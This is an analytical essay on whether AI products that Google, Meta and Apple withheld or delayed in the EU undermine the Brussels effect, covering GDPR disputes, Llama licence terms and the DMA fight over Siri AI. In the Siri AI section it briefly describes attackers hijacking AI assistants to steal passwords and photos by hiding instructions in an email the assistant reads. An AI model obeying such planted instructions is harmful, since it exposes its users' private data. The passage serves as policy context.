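# AI products withheld from the EU as evidence against the Brussels effect

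## What the Brussels effect predicts, and what a withheld product can show

The Brussels effect is the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU through market forces or imitation, without any agreement requiring it. Since 2023, Google, Meta, Apple and other companies have released AI products elsewhere while delaying or withholding them in the EU. Critics take this as a sign that companies can offer different AI products in different markets, in which case EU AI rules would change little outside Europe.

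### Bradford's thesis

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the Brussels effect. In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) argued that EU rules become entrenched in other markets even when the EU doesn't work through international institutions or seek other nations' cooperation. Bradford published a book of the same title in 2020. In a review titled *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect*, Patrin (2021) judged that the book added little to the basic theory but gave it new empirical support.

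The Brussels effect takes two forms. The de facto effect occurs when companies follow EU rules in other markets although no law there requires it. A company that has already paid to meet the EU standard may find it cheaper to sell the same product everywhere than to keep a separate version for markets with laxer rules. The de jure effect occurs when other governments adopt laws modelled on EU ones. Companies sometimes push for these laws, because an exporter that already meets the EU standard wants its domestic competitors to bear the same cost. Withheld products are mainly evidence about the de facto effect, since a government can copy an EU law regardless of which products Apple or Meta sells in the EU.

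Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, a shorter version of the original article, set out five conditions, including these four. The regulating power needs a large market, because companies weigh the value of access against the cost of adjusting. It needs the expertise to write rules and the authority to punish or exclude companies that break them. It must prefer strict rules, since a lax standard gives nobody abroad a reason to change. Its rules must also apply to inelastic targets, which cannot easily move away. European consumers stay in Europe when a product rule tightens, whereas capital can leave when a tax rises.

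Those four conditions explain why a company obeys EU rules inside the EU. For the rules to spread beyond the EU, the company's product or conduct must also be non-divisible, meaning that the company cannot keep what it does in the EU separate from what it does elsewhere, or cannot do so cheaply. Bradford (2021) said in an interview in *The European Union in a globalised world* that this condition "does the most analytical work in the theory".

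Non-divisibility can be legal, technical or economic. The standard legal example is a merger. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell. Both companies were American and the US authorities had cleared the deal, but the EU's decision ended it worldwide, because two companies cannot merge in one market and stay separate in another. Bradford's technical example is Google, which found it hard to isolate the data it collected in the EU and so adjusted its worldwide operations to European privacy standards. Economic non-divisibility comes from economies of scale. After the EU tightened its rules on chemicals with the REACH regulation, Dow Chemical announced that all its production would comply, wherever it was sold, because separate production for separate markets would have cost too much. Reputation can also lead a company to apply EU rules everywhere, when it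 does not want customers elsewhere to think that it treats Europeans better.

Many products and practices are divisible, and for these the thesis predicts only that companies will follow EU rules within the EU. Film distributors gave DVDs region codes so that they could vary content, price and release date by region. A multinational can follow European rules on working hours in Europe and looser ones at home. Patrin noted that food is often divisible too, because companies already customise it for different countries' tastes. What counts as divisible can also change. Bradford expected that technology companies might one day find a way to separate their services by market, and in the interview she said that geo-blocking, which means refusing or changing an online service according to the user's location, could make non-divisibility less common.

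The thesis also allows for companies that forgo the EU, which Bradford wrote is likely when adjustment is expensive and other markets are open. An EU directive on recycling and toxic metals in cars hardly affected American carmakers, who sold almost no cars there, but it changed what Korean and Japanese manufacturers made. She thought companies would rarely leave the EU market, because few could recoup the lost revenue elsewhere. But a company with many products can withhold one of them and keep selling the rest.

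### The EU laws and the forecasts of 2022

Three EU laws matter most for the AI cases. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs the use of personal data and gives people rights over it, such as the right to have it erased. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets competition rules for gatekeepers, the companies whose large digital platforms the European Commission (the EU's executive) has designated. Gatekeepers may not, for example, favour their own products in search results, and in some cases they must offer interoperability, which lets rival products use the same functions of a device or system as the gatekeeper's own. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models, and its duties apply in stages.

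Researchers first asked whether the AI Act would have a Brussels effect while it was still a draft. The more detailed forecast came from *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by the economist Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The paper splits a company's response to a new EU rule into two decisions. The company decides whether to stay in the EU market. If it stays, it also decides whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere too or to offer a different version outside the EU, which the paper calls differentiation. Under the paper's definition, a de facto effect requires a company to stay and to sell the compliant version outside the EU.

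A company that sells in the EU must pay the fixed cost of building a compliant version whether it offers one version worldwide or two, so that cost doesn't affect the choice. Selling the compliant version elsewhere may lose some revenue, if customers there like it less, and may add running costs, such as wages for extra staff to oversee the system. Keeping two versions avoids the lost revenue and added running costs, but the company must then develop and maintain both. Selling one version is more profitable when keeping a second would cost more than it saves in revenue and running costs.

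The cost of a second version depends largely on how early in development it must split from the first. Siegmann and Anderljung called this split forking. A developer chooses a design, gathers data, trains a model, adjusts it for particular uses and adds an interface. If a rule requires different training data, the developer may have to train a separate model. Economies of scale are greatest at that stage, because one trained model can serve many products and each additional customer adds little cost. If a rule requires only a notice that the user is talking to a machine, the developer can add it to the interface for European users only. Tesla forked late to comply with revised European rules on driver assistance, which are separate from the AI Act. It cut back Autopilot in Europe through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

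On this basis, Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of the AI Act to have a de facto effect. They thought it most likely for medical devices and other products already under EU safety rules, plausible for software that manages workers, and likely for some large general-purpose models if compliance affected how they were trained. They expected less from the DMA, because a company could cheaply run different pricing strategies in different places and the conduct that the DMA forbids might be profitable enough to continue elsewhere. They offered this as a hypothesis and did not study the law closely, but they also thought that the DMA and its companion law on online content might do more than the AI Act to shape how large technology companies deploy AI in Europe. Apple's later delays, which it blamed on the DMA, are in an area where they had expected a weak effect.

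Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected only a limited effect. In *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published by Brookings in June 2022, Engler argued that the effect would depend on how closely a system is tied into an international platform. LinkedIn's recommendation algorithms learn from a worldwide network of users, so a change made for Europe would tend to reach everyone. But Engler considered code far more flexible than a factory production line, and a firm that builds hiring software for individual employers already makes many separate models, so it could apply the EU's rules only to those used in the EU.

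The two forecasts are more alike than their headlines suggest. Engler was more confident than Siegmann and Anderljung that websites would disclose their chatbots worldwide, because the change is trivial. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that such a trivial change could just as easily be confined to Europe. Engler and Anderljung debated the forecasts online that November at the invitation of Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank. In the transcript, *Policy Debate* (2022), Anderljung suggested that they might agree on all the substance and differ only over how to summarise it.

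Neither forecast discussed withheld products in much detail. Siegmann and Anderljung did consider who might leave the EU market, and concluded that ordinary buyers would not, since people do not emigrate because a restaurant or an AI product has become more expensive. Business customers can leave more easily, and a hedge fund might move its assets. Sellers were more likely to hold back, because as compliance grew more expensive, developers might "delay or avoid introducing products in the EU" and launch in other markets first. Siegmann and Anderljung expected this burden to fall hardest on small companies, since large ones already have departments to deal with new rules. But the best-known delays have come from some of the largest companies in the world, so the cost of employing compliance staff is unlikely to be the main explanation.

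### A worked example

An invented example shows how the decision to withhold relates to the choice between one version and two. Suppose a firm can earn 80 from an AI product outside the EU and 20 inside it. A version that complies with EU law costs 4 to build. If the firm sells that version everywhere, it loses 5 of its revenue outside the EU, because customers there prefer the original. If it keeps both versions, it loses none of that revenue but pays an extra cost, F, to maintain them.

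One global version then yields 80 − 5 + 20 − 4 = 91, while two versions yield 80 + 20 − 4 − F = 96 − F. The global version yields more whenever F is above 5. If F is 8, the firm sells the compliant version worldwide, which is a de facto Brussels effect, but if F is 2, it sells that version only in Europe.

If offering the product in the EU at all also carries an expected legal cost of 18, both ways of serving the EU yield 18 less, while withholding the product still yields 80. This cost might represent the chance of a fine, an order to withdraw the product, or a long dispute over what the law requires.

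| Option | F = 8, no legal cost | F = 2, no legal cost | F = 8, legal cost 18 | F = 2, legal cost 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One global version | 91 | 91 | 73 | 73 |
| Two versions | 88 | 94 | 70 | 76 |
| Withhold from the EU | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

With the legal cost included, the firm withholds the product whether F is 8 or 2. Someone who knows only that the product is missing from Europe cannot tell which value F has, and so cannot tell whether the product is divisible in the sense that matters to Bradford's thesis.

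At intermediate legal costs, withholding is even evidence against the critics' conclusion. If the legal cost is 12, the firm with an F of 2 can still make 82 by running two versions, so it launches in the EU. The firm with an F of 8 can make at most 79, so it stays out. The firm that withholds its product is therefore the one for which a separate European version is expensive.

A withheld product shows that the firm judged its EU revenue would not cover the expected cost of serving the EU, which is evidence against the belief that the European market is too valuable for anyone to pass up. It also shows that the firm can exclude the EU cheaply. The example treats exclusion as free, and Siegmann and Anderljung expected that telling European customers from others, by internet address or app store, would cost little. A firm that runs two versions has to do the same sorting, so that part of the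 cost of differentiation is low. The cost of building and maintaining a second version remains unknown, because a firm that withholds never builds one. While the product is missing, EU rules have not changed what the firm sells elsewhere, so the Brussels effect has failed in that instance, whatever the reason.

The version that eventually arrives is more informative than the delay. Suppose that talks with a regulator reduce the legal cost in the invented example from 18 to 3. Both firms now enter the EU. The firm with an F of 8 sells the compliant version everywhere, for 88, and the firm with an F of 2 keeps it for Europe, for 91. An EU-only version counts against the Brussels effect, as Tesla's update did. A worldwide change counts in favour of it, provided that EU law prompted the change and the firm had not planned it anyway. A product may also reach Europe late and unaltered, because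 the regulator's doubts have gone or the firm has decided to accept the risk. The rule has then delayed the product in Europe without changing it anywhere, so the firm has no new standard to carry abroad.

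## Data protection law: Google's Bard and Meta's Llama models

The earliest well-known delays came from the GDPR, years before most of the AI Act's duties applied. Google and Meta both held products back while European regulators examined how they used personal data.

### Google's Bard

Google opened Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, to people in the United States and the United Kingdom on 21 March 2023. In May it announced a "worldwide" launch that, as Neowin noted, excluded the EU. Google told the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to bring Bard to the EU in mid-June. The DPC leads GDPR enforcement against most large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland.

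According to Silicon Republic, the DPC's deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, said that the regulator had received no detailed briefing and no data protection impact assessment, in which a company identifies how its use of personal data could harm people and how it will reduce the risk. The DPC sent Google detailed questions, and Google paused the launch. The regulator had not banned Bard, and the GDPR does not generally require companies to get approval before launching a product. But Google had reason to be careful, because Italy's regulator had temporarily banned ChatGPT that March, according to DW's *Google's AI model faces probe over data use in EU*.

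Bard opened in the EU on 13 July 2023, sixteen weeks after its first launch. According to The Irish Times (2023), Doyle said Google had by then explained its use of data more clearly and changed the controls it gave users. Google also agreed to review the service and report to the DPC after three months. Fortune (2023) reported that users could now opt out of data collection. The German data protection blog datenschutz-notizen listed a "privacy hub", opt-outs from personalisation and model training, and ways to manage saved conversations. According to CPO Magazine, Google reportedly gave regulators an impact assessment but did not publish it.

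The assessment and the three-month report went only to regulators. It is unclear whether Google limited the privacy hub and the opt-outs to Europe. The reported changes were all to the interface, not the underlying model. Siegmann and Anderljung expected a separate European version to cost least at the interface, so Google could have made these changes only in Europe or everywhere at little expense. Bard is therefore weak evidence about divisibility either way.

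Bard had been available in the UK since March, although the UK kept the GDPR almost unchanged when it left the EU. The ICO (2023), the British data protection regulator, wrote to Google on 15 June to ask for any impact assessment of Bard or of PaLM 2, the language model behind it. The Irish regulator wanted the same kind of document, but the ICO sent its letter nearly three months after the UK launch.

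Google still faced legal risk after Bard reached the EU. On 12 September 2024 the Data Protection Commission (2024) opened a formal inquiry into PaLM 2, which Google had by then replaced with its Gemini models. The inquiry concerns whether Google carried out any assessment that the GDPR required before it used Europeans' personal data to develop the model. A company deciding whether to launch in the EU therefore has to allow for a dispute that may arise more than a year later.

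### Gemini and AI Overviews

Google released the Gemini mobile app in the United States in February 2024 and in the EU that June. It introduced AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, in the United States in May 2024 and in Britain that August, but did not offer them in the EU until March 2025, and then in only eight member states.

Google has kept some newer features out of Europe altogether. One is Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini use a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search data in its answers. Google introduced it in January 2026 and extended it to most of the world in April, as Çıtak (2026) reported in *Google expands Personal Intelligence globally to all Gemini languages*. As of September 2026, it was still unavailable in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria, according to Google's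 *Personal Intelligence* page.

Gemini Spark, an agent that can use a person's browser, saved passwords and logged-in accounts to do tasks such as starting a flight booking, was also unavailable in the same places. Google extended Spark to more than 160 countries in July 2026 and gave no reason for leaving these places out, according to The Next Web's *Google adds three features to its AI plans, and keeps a fourth* (2026).

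The list of exclusions fits data protection law better than the DMA, since the UK and Switzerland are outside the DMA but have privacy laws much like the GDPR. Nigeria also adopted a data protection law resembling the GDPR in 2023. The fit is loose, though, because Brazil has a similar law and Google did not exclude it from Personal Intelligence. Google may also find it simpler to treat most of Europe as one region.

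The Next Web noted that European subscribers pay the same prices for Google's AI plans as subscribers elsewhere and receive most of the other features. Google has withheld the Spark agent from them, but it has also differentiated the subscription by selling one version with Spark and another without. These cases show only that Google's products are divisible by feature.

### Meta's statement of July 2024

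Meta did give a reason for withholding its models. In May 2024 it announced that it would train AI on public posts by Facebook and Instagram users, starting in June. Meta said it had briefed EU regulators months earlier and received little feedback, and had sent EU users more than two billion notifications explaining how to opt out. In June it paused the plan. Axios' *Scoop* says Meta was ordered to pause, but according to DW, the DPC said Meta made the decision after "intensive engagement" with the regulator. Within weeks, privacy regulators across the region sent Meta dozens of questions.

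On 17 July Meta told Axios that it would release a multimodal Llama model in the coming months, but not in the EU, because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Llama was Meta's family of open-weight models, which developers can download and run under a licence. A multimodal model handles images, audio or video as well as text. Meta planned to withhold later multimodal models from the EU too, but it would still offer a larger, text-only Llama model there.

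Meta complained about the GDPR, not the AI Act. A representative said that European regulators took much longer than others to interpret existing law, and that Meta needed European data for its products to reflect the region's language and culture. Meta also said that Google and OpenAI were already training on European data.

This does not fully explain the decision. The GDPR covers personal data in text as well as pictures, and a dispute about training on posts would seem to affect both kinds of model. Meta may have thought images and video riskier because they often show identifiable people. It may also have wanted to pressure regulators, and a model planned for its smart glasses gave it leverage. Axios' *Tech giants up ante by withholding products from EU* called withholding one of American technology companies' strongest bargaining tools. Meta used similar tactics that week in Brazil,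 where it suspended its generative AI tools after a privacy dispute.

### How the Llama licence divides the market

Meta released its first multimodal Llama models, part of the Llama 3.2 series, in September 2024. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), anyone with the files can copy them across a border. Meta could not prevent that, so it restricted who had the right to use the weights.

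Anyone who accepts the Llama licence must also follow a use policy. In the policy for Llama 3.2, Meta wrote that the rights to its multimodal models "are not being granted to you" if you are an individual domiciled in the EU or a company with its principal place of business there. Meta used the same terms for Llama 4 in April 2025. In both policies, it added that the restriction "does not apply to end users of a product or service" that contains the models. Durner noted in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, also displayed a notice that Meta had disallowed access from the EU.

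According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the clause allows a company based outside the EU to build a product on the models and sell it to customers in the EU, even if developers in its EU office do the work. Someone who lives in the EU and works for such a company may use the models for that job but not for a personal project. A start-up in Lyon therefore cannot lawfully build an app on a multimodal Llama model, while an American competitor can hire programmers in Lyon to build the same app and sell it there. Axios had reported in July that the decision might also stop companies outside the EU from selling such products in Europe, but the licence allows it.

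A hobbyist in the EU can get a copy from someone else and ignore the clause at little risk. A company that does the same risks a lawsuit from Meta, and questions from customers or investors about whether it has the right to use the model at the centre of its product. The licence can therefore divide the commercial market even though it doesn't control where the files go.

Dividing the market cost Meta very little. A DVD region code requires discs and players that recognise it, whereas Meta only had to add a paragraph to its terms and block some downloads. But, as in the worked example, the clause doesn't show what a separate European version of the model would have cost. The clause also didn't give Europeans any privacy protection that others lacked. They could still use products built on the models, and excluding developers in the EU didn't remove anyone's photographs from the training data.

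### Meta resumes training in the EU

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, on which the national regulators sit, issued an opinion on AI models at the DPC's request. The Board accepted that a developer might train on personal data without consent under the GDPR's legitimate interest provision. The developer must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that people's rights do not outweigh it. The Board left individual cases to national regulators but said that safeguards, such as letting people opt out, could affect the result.

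Meta introduced its assistant, Meta AI, in the EU before resuming training. American users had had the assistant since September 2023, and Fortune (2024) attributed the delay in Europe to privacy authorities. Meta announced in March 2025 that the assistant would reach 41 European countries, starting with a chat function in six languages (*Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant*, 2025). McKay reported in *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities* that European users got fewer features than Americans and that Meta had not trained the assistant on data from its EU users. By then Meta was offering Europeans a more limited version of the assistant instead of withholding it.

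In April 2025 Meta said it would train on public posts by adults in the EU and on their conversations with Meta AI, unless they objected. The DPC said in May that Meta had responded to its concerns with clearer notices, an easier objection form and more time for people to use it. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an emergency order to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May, finding on a preliminary assessment that Meta's plan broke neither the GDPR nor the DMA. Meta began training a few days later.

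In Bradford's example, Google had found it hard to isolate its EU data, but Meta kept EU users' posts out of its training data for about a year while it continued to develop models. It also gave Europeans a right to object that it did not offer Americans, so in this case the protection did not extend beyond Europe.

The model itself was harder to split by region, because Meta does not train a separate one for each continent. When a European objects to training on their posts, Meta must leave those posts out of a model that people use in Chicago as well as in Berlin. This resembles Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast that rules on training would reach further than rules on the interface. But it falls short of a de facto Brussels effect, because the GDPR itself requires Meta to respect the objection and people outside Europe gain no new protection.

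### The same law in the UK

Meta treated the UK differently from the EU, as Google had. In July 2024 it told Axios that it would release the multimodal model in the UK, whose law is nearly identical to the GDPR, because it did not face the same uncertainty there. Meta had paused training on British users' posts in June, after the ICO raised concerns. In September it announced it would resume with a simpler objection form. The ICO said it had not approved the plan and would monitor it. Meta AI launched in the UK in October, in an expansion that excluded the EU, as TechRadar reported in *Meta AI can imagine anything… except operating in the EU*.

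| Meta's decision | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses training on users' posts | June 2024 | June 2024 |
| Announces that it will resume | September 2024 | April 2025 |
| Launches Meta AI | October 2024 | March 2025, with chat only |
| Licenses multimodal Llama models to local developers | Yes | No |

Meta waited three months in the UK and ten in the EU, and differences in the text of the law cannot explain much of that gap. In the EU, several national regulators had questions, and the Irish Data Protection Commission sought an opinion from the European Data Protection Board. In the terms of the worked example, Meta's expected legal cost was higher in the EU, although a compliant product would have cost about the same to build for either market.

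The Llama case is a poor test of whether strict standards spread. Meta accepted nearly the same standard in the UK. It objected to how long European regulators took to settle what the standard meant, and a vague but lenient law could have caused a similar delay.

### The reply from privacy and consumer groups

Privacy campaigners replied that Meta could have avoided the dispute. noyb, a Vienna group founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints against Meta's training plan in eleven European countries in June 2024. It argued that Meta could lawfully train on the posts of anyone who agreed, but had chosen not to ask. When Meta prepared to resume in 2025, noyb added that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had built strong models without a social network's data. Verbraucherzentrale NRW also wanted Meta to get consent first. On this view, a company that wants to sell AI in Europe should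 design a product that complies with the law, and regulators are not to blame if the company fails to do so.

Meta had a lawful option from the start, as the groups said. It would probably have collected much less data by asking users, since most people ignore such requests, but it could have released the models. Google and OpenAI were selling multimodal models in the EU under the same law at the time, so the uncertainty did not make a launch impossible.

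The Cologne court, however, rejected the campaigners' reading of the GDPR, at least provisionally, and accepted that Meta could rely on an opt-out. Meta had proposed an opt-out in May 2024 and started training with a revised one a year later. The delay supports Meta's complaint that it waited too long for an answer, though the DPC obtained better notices and an easier form in the meantime. Neither side's argument explains why Meta kept the restriction on multimodal models in the Llama 4 terms, which it published four months after the Board's opinion.

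### Meta's models in 2026

Meta has since released multimodal models in the EU. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which the AI Act requires, states that Meta placed Muse Spark on the EU market on 8 April 2026. AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026), an evaluation of that summary by researchers in Dublin, gives the same date for the model's publication, so the EU release does not appear to have been delayed. According to Meta, the training data included text, images, video and audio, some of it from Facebook and Instagram. Some new features of the Meta AI app still launched first in the United States, according to Engadget's *Meta's Muse Spark model brings reasoning capabilities to the Meta AI app* (2026).

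The open-weight models have changed too. In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a smaller multimodal model, under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence with no country restrictions, so the start-up in Lyon may build on this model. In October Meta released a much larger multimodal model under its own licence. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions no European exclusion, and the companies offering the model include the Dutch firm Nebius. The old restriction still applies to the multimodal Llama models.

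Meta still launches products later in the EU. It introduced Muse, a personal agent that can work through a user's connected accounts, on 8 September 2026, as ABC News reported in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Muse reached the EU 90 days later, on 7 December. Users there choose which accounts it can read, and a separate setting controls whether Meta may use their conversations to improve its models, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026). The setting would be a small de facto Brussels effect if Meta added it because of EU law and also gave it to users elsewhere, but if only EU users have it, Meta has again confined a privacy control to the EU.

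## Competition law: Apple Intelligence and Siri AI

Apple has twice released AI features elsewhere while keeping them off iPhones in the EU. Apple blamed the DMA, whereas Meta had complained about privacy regulators. Both times, people in the EU could use the same features on a Mac.

### The duty to open the phone to rivals

The DMA covers only the platforms that the Commission has designated. A platform normally qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The Commission designated iOS, the iPhone's operating system, in September 2023. It added the iPad's system in April 2024. The iPad had slightly too few users to qualify normally, but many businesses relied on it to reach their customers. The Commission has not designated the systems that run the Mac, the Apple Watch or the Vision Pro headset.

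The owner of a designated operating system must give rival services, free of charge, effective interoperability with the same hardware and software features that its own services use. It may protect the system's integrity only through measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate, and it must justify them.

For an AI assistant, this duty extends to the user's data and control of other apps. Siri AI, which Apple (2026) introduced in June 2026, can find a hotel confirmation number in an old email, answer questions about what is on the screen and carry out tasks in other apps. It does this with an index of the user's data and a set of app controls, both kept on the device. According to MacRumors' *Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU Over Siri AI Launch* (2026), the Commission holds that rival assistants must get access to the same capabilities, so that they can do many of the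 same tasks if the user consents.

The duty depends on what Apple's own services can do. If Siri AI isn't on European iPhones, Apple has no Siri AI functions there to share. Apple therefore takes on the duty if it launches the assistant and can lawfully avoid it by not launching.

### The first delay, 2024–25

In June 2024, Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for writing, summarising notifications and making images. Later that month it said it did not expect to offer these features, or two others for viewing or sharing a phone's screen, in the EU that year. It cited "regulatory uncertainties" created by the DMA and said the interoperability rules might force it to weaken privacy and security. It did not say which parts of Apple Intelligence it would have to open, or to whom.

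When Apple released the features in the United States that October, people in the EU could use them on a Mac set to US English. On iPhones and iPads, Apple blocked them for people who were in the EU and had an account registered there, but not for people who met only one of those conditions.

Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones in April 2025 with iOS 18.4, about five months after its American launch (Aymeric, 2026, *Siri AI*). Europeans got the features that Americans already had. Apple announced no special European version and no new access for rivals in return. The DMA, or Apple's worry about it, delayed the product in Europe without changing it anywhere.

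Language may explain some of the wait. The update that brought Apple Intelligence to European iPhones also added French, German, Italian and Spanish, and Apple had less to gain from an English-only launch in the EU. But language doesn't explain why European Mac owners got the English version in October and iPhone owners didn't.

A shorter delay followed with live translation on AirPods, which Apple released in September 2025 but did not bring to the EU until December. Apple said it needed more engineering time to comply with the DMA. Between the two releases, it published a statement on the DMA's effects on EU users and urged the Commission, which was reviewing the law, to repeal it and replace it with something more suitable.

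### Siri AI, 2026

On 8 June 2026, the day it introduced Siri AI, Apple announced that the assistant would not come to iPhones or iPads in the EU with that autumn's software (Apple, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, 2026). Stan (2026) pointed out in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that this time Apple gave no timeline.

| Device | Has the Commission designated its operating system? | Siri AI in the EU at launch |
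|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Yes | No |
| iPad | Yes | No |
| Mac | No | Yes |
| Vision Pro | No | Yes |
| Apple Watch | No | No, because it needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI |

Apple's exclusion covers only the 27 member states, unlike Google's for Personal Intelligence. Apple also barred developers in the EU from testing or using the new Siri features in their iPhone apps. Like Meta's licence, the ban puts a developer in Lyon at a disadvantage to one in California, even if both sell mainly to Americans.

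Apple objected to what it called the Commission's "extreme interpretation" of the DMA. Apple said that once Siri AI launched in the EU, the company would have to let any assistant read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act in any app without the user's continuing oversight. It pointed to research in which attackers hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. An attacker might do this by hiding instructions in an email that the assistant reads. Siri AI could face the same kind of attack, but Apple controls its defences.

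Apple's proposed solution was the Trusted System Agent, software that would stand between a rival assistant and the phone. Apple published no technical design, but presumably a user could ask ChatGPT to find a hotel booking, and ChatGPT would pass the request to Apple's software instead of searching the mailbox itself. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU first and introduce the Trusted System Agent gradually over 18 months. It said the Commission rejected this and every other proposal Apple made.

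Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, gave a different account the next day. He said the decision was Apple's alone and that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products", according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). He said Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption, which the Commission would not grant, instead of looking for a compliant solution. MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe* also quotes him as saying that Apple had been unable to develop interoperability that met EU privacy and security standards.

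Apple's "gradual rollout" and Regnier's "exemption" seem to refer to the same 18-month period, during which Siri AI would have had access to the phone that its rivals lacked. A Commission official told the Financial Times that this could have entrenched Siri AI for at least two years before others could compete, MacRumors reported. MacTechNews' *Bloomberg: Siri AI in der EU kann noch lange dauern* (2026) reports that some critics suspect Apple wanted the time to sign up subscribers to iCloud, its paid storage service. In November Apple began testing daily limits on Siri AI, with paid upgrades for people who want more, so a head start could bring in revenue.

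The two sides also disagree about how hard Apple tried to find a solution. The Commission official said that contact over the Trusted System Agent had been limited and that Apple had offered no detail beyond the general idea. Apple said it had spent months proposing solutions. Neither claim can be checked without the correspondence.

Regnier was right that Apple may launch Siri AI whenever it likes. But from that day it would have to give rivals equivalent access or risk a DMA fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. Actual fines have been much smaller. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million, less than 1% of its turnover, for breaking a different DMA rule on how app developers may steer customers to offers outside the App Store.

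### From the July talks to December

Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, held a call with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, on 30 June. A Commission spokesperson called the talks constructive and said work was continuing, according to Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook*. By then, EU officials had received hundreds of emails from consumers who accused them of denying Europeans the new technology.

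Apple released Siri AI elsewhere on 14 September, in English. On 4 October Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, wrote that he expected no launch on European iPhones before 2027 and that the wait could be much longer. He saw a delay of about five months, as with Apple Intelligence, as the best case.

Apple's tone softened soon afterwards. On 13 October it announced HomeView, a home tablet with a speaker, and said in the small print that it would not sell the device in the EU. It added that it was working constructively with the EU to find a way forward (Schwuchow, *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*, 2026). In November Schwuchow relayed a German podcaster's report from an Apple event that the mood was more optimistic than the small print suggested. In mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), he guessed that Siri AI would arrive in spring 2027 with iOS 27.5, but Apple has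 not confirmed that date.

Apple released Siri AI in more languages on 26 October and put HomeView on sale on 13 November, but by then it had not announced a launch of Siri AI on iPhones in Europe. No report of one had appeared by early December.

### Risk or pressure?

In June 2024, within days of the first delay, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, called the announcement a "stunning" declaration that Apple knew this was "another way of disabling competition where they have a stronghold already". Apple denied that the delay was punitive and said it wanted to work with the Commission on a safe way to offer the features. In 2026, Gurman thought Apple was using the absence of Siri AI as leverage, hoping that frustrated customers would press the Commission to give way.

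Apple withheld Siri AI from European iPhones but not Macs, so it is hard to doubt that the DMA affected its decision. Unfinished software or missing languages would have held up the Mac version too. But the duty to open the phone could expose users' data and would also end Siri's advantage over other assistants, and either would give Apple a reason to withhold Siri AI.

Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* argues that the Mac undermines Apple's security case, because Mac users can already install AI assistants with few restrictions and Apple launched Siri AI there anyway. The objection is partly persuasive, though Apple has always kept the iPhone more closed than the Mac. It doesn't address the legal risk, because launching on the Mac doesn't oblige Apple to open anything.

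Schwuchow thought Apple could have offered a reduced Siri AI in Europe, as Google does with Gemini. Apple instead withheld all of it from iPhones, including the writing tools and the app for revisiting old conversations. Those features seem to need less access to private data than a search through someone's messages, so withholding them looks more like pressure than caution. But even a reduced assistant might use the phone's side button, camera or screen in ways that rivals could demand to copy, so Apple may not have seen a version that was clearly safe to launch.

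Apple also kept Siri AI and its other new AI features out of China, on every device. China has no DMA, so Apple evidently withholds products for regulatory reasons even where it isn't campaigning against a law. Apple wrote one sentence about China, saying it was working through regulatory requirements, but published a separate statement about the EU in which a senior executive accused regulators of refusing to engage constructively. It had called for the DMA's repeal nine months earlier, and every feature missing from the EU helps it make that argument. By the autumn, MacRumors was reporting that Apple would soon enable some of its AI features in China.

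Apple's past conduct gives some reason to doubt its warnings. In 2024 it said that interoperability might compromise its products, and the next spring it launched Apple Intelligence in the EU apparently unchanged. Google has also kept its assistant on Android phones in the EU while the Commission consults on how Android should comply with the DMA, so a gatekeeper can keep offering a product during such a dispute. Still, Siri AI can do far more with a user's data than the 2024 features could, and a rival with the same access could do more harm.

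A detailed design for the Trusted System Agent, sent to the Commission before June 2026, would support Apple's account, as would evidence that engineers were building it. Apple reportedly told the French site Numerama that none of its engineers were working on opening Siri AI to competitors. That could mean Apple was running a pressure campaign, or that it saw no point in building what the Commission had turned down. If Apple eventually launches with the direct access for rivals that it called dangerous, its warnings will look exaggerated. If it launches with a working intermediary that the Commission accepts, the security problem was probably real and the main dispute was over the 18 months.

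### What Apple can separate

Apple can offer Siri AI on laptops in France, disable it on iPhones there and still offer it on iPhones in Switzerland. This is strong evidence that Apple can divide its products by feature, device and country. Nearly 27% of Apple's sales come from Europe, but withholding Siri AI puts only a small part of them at risk, because most Europeans will probably keep buying iPhones without it.

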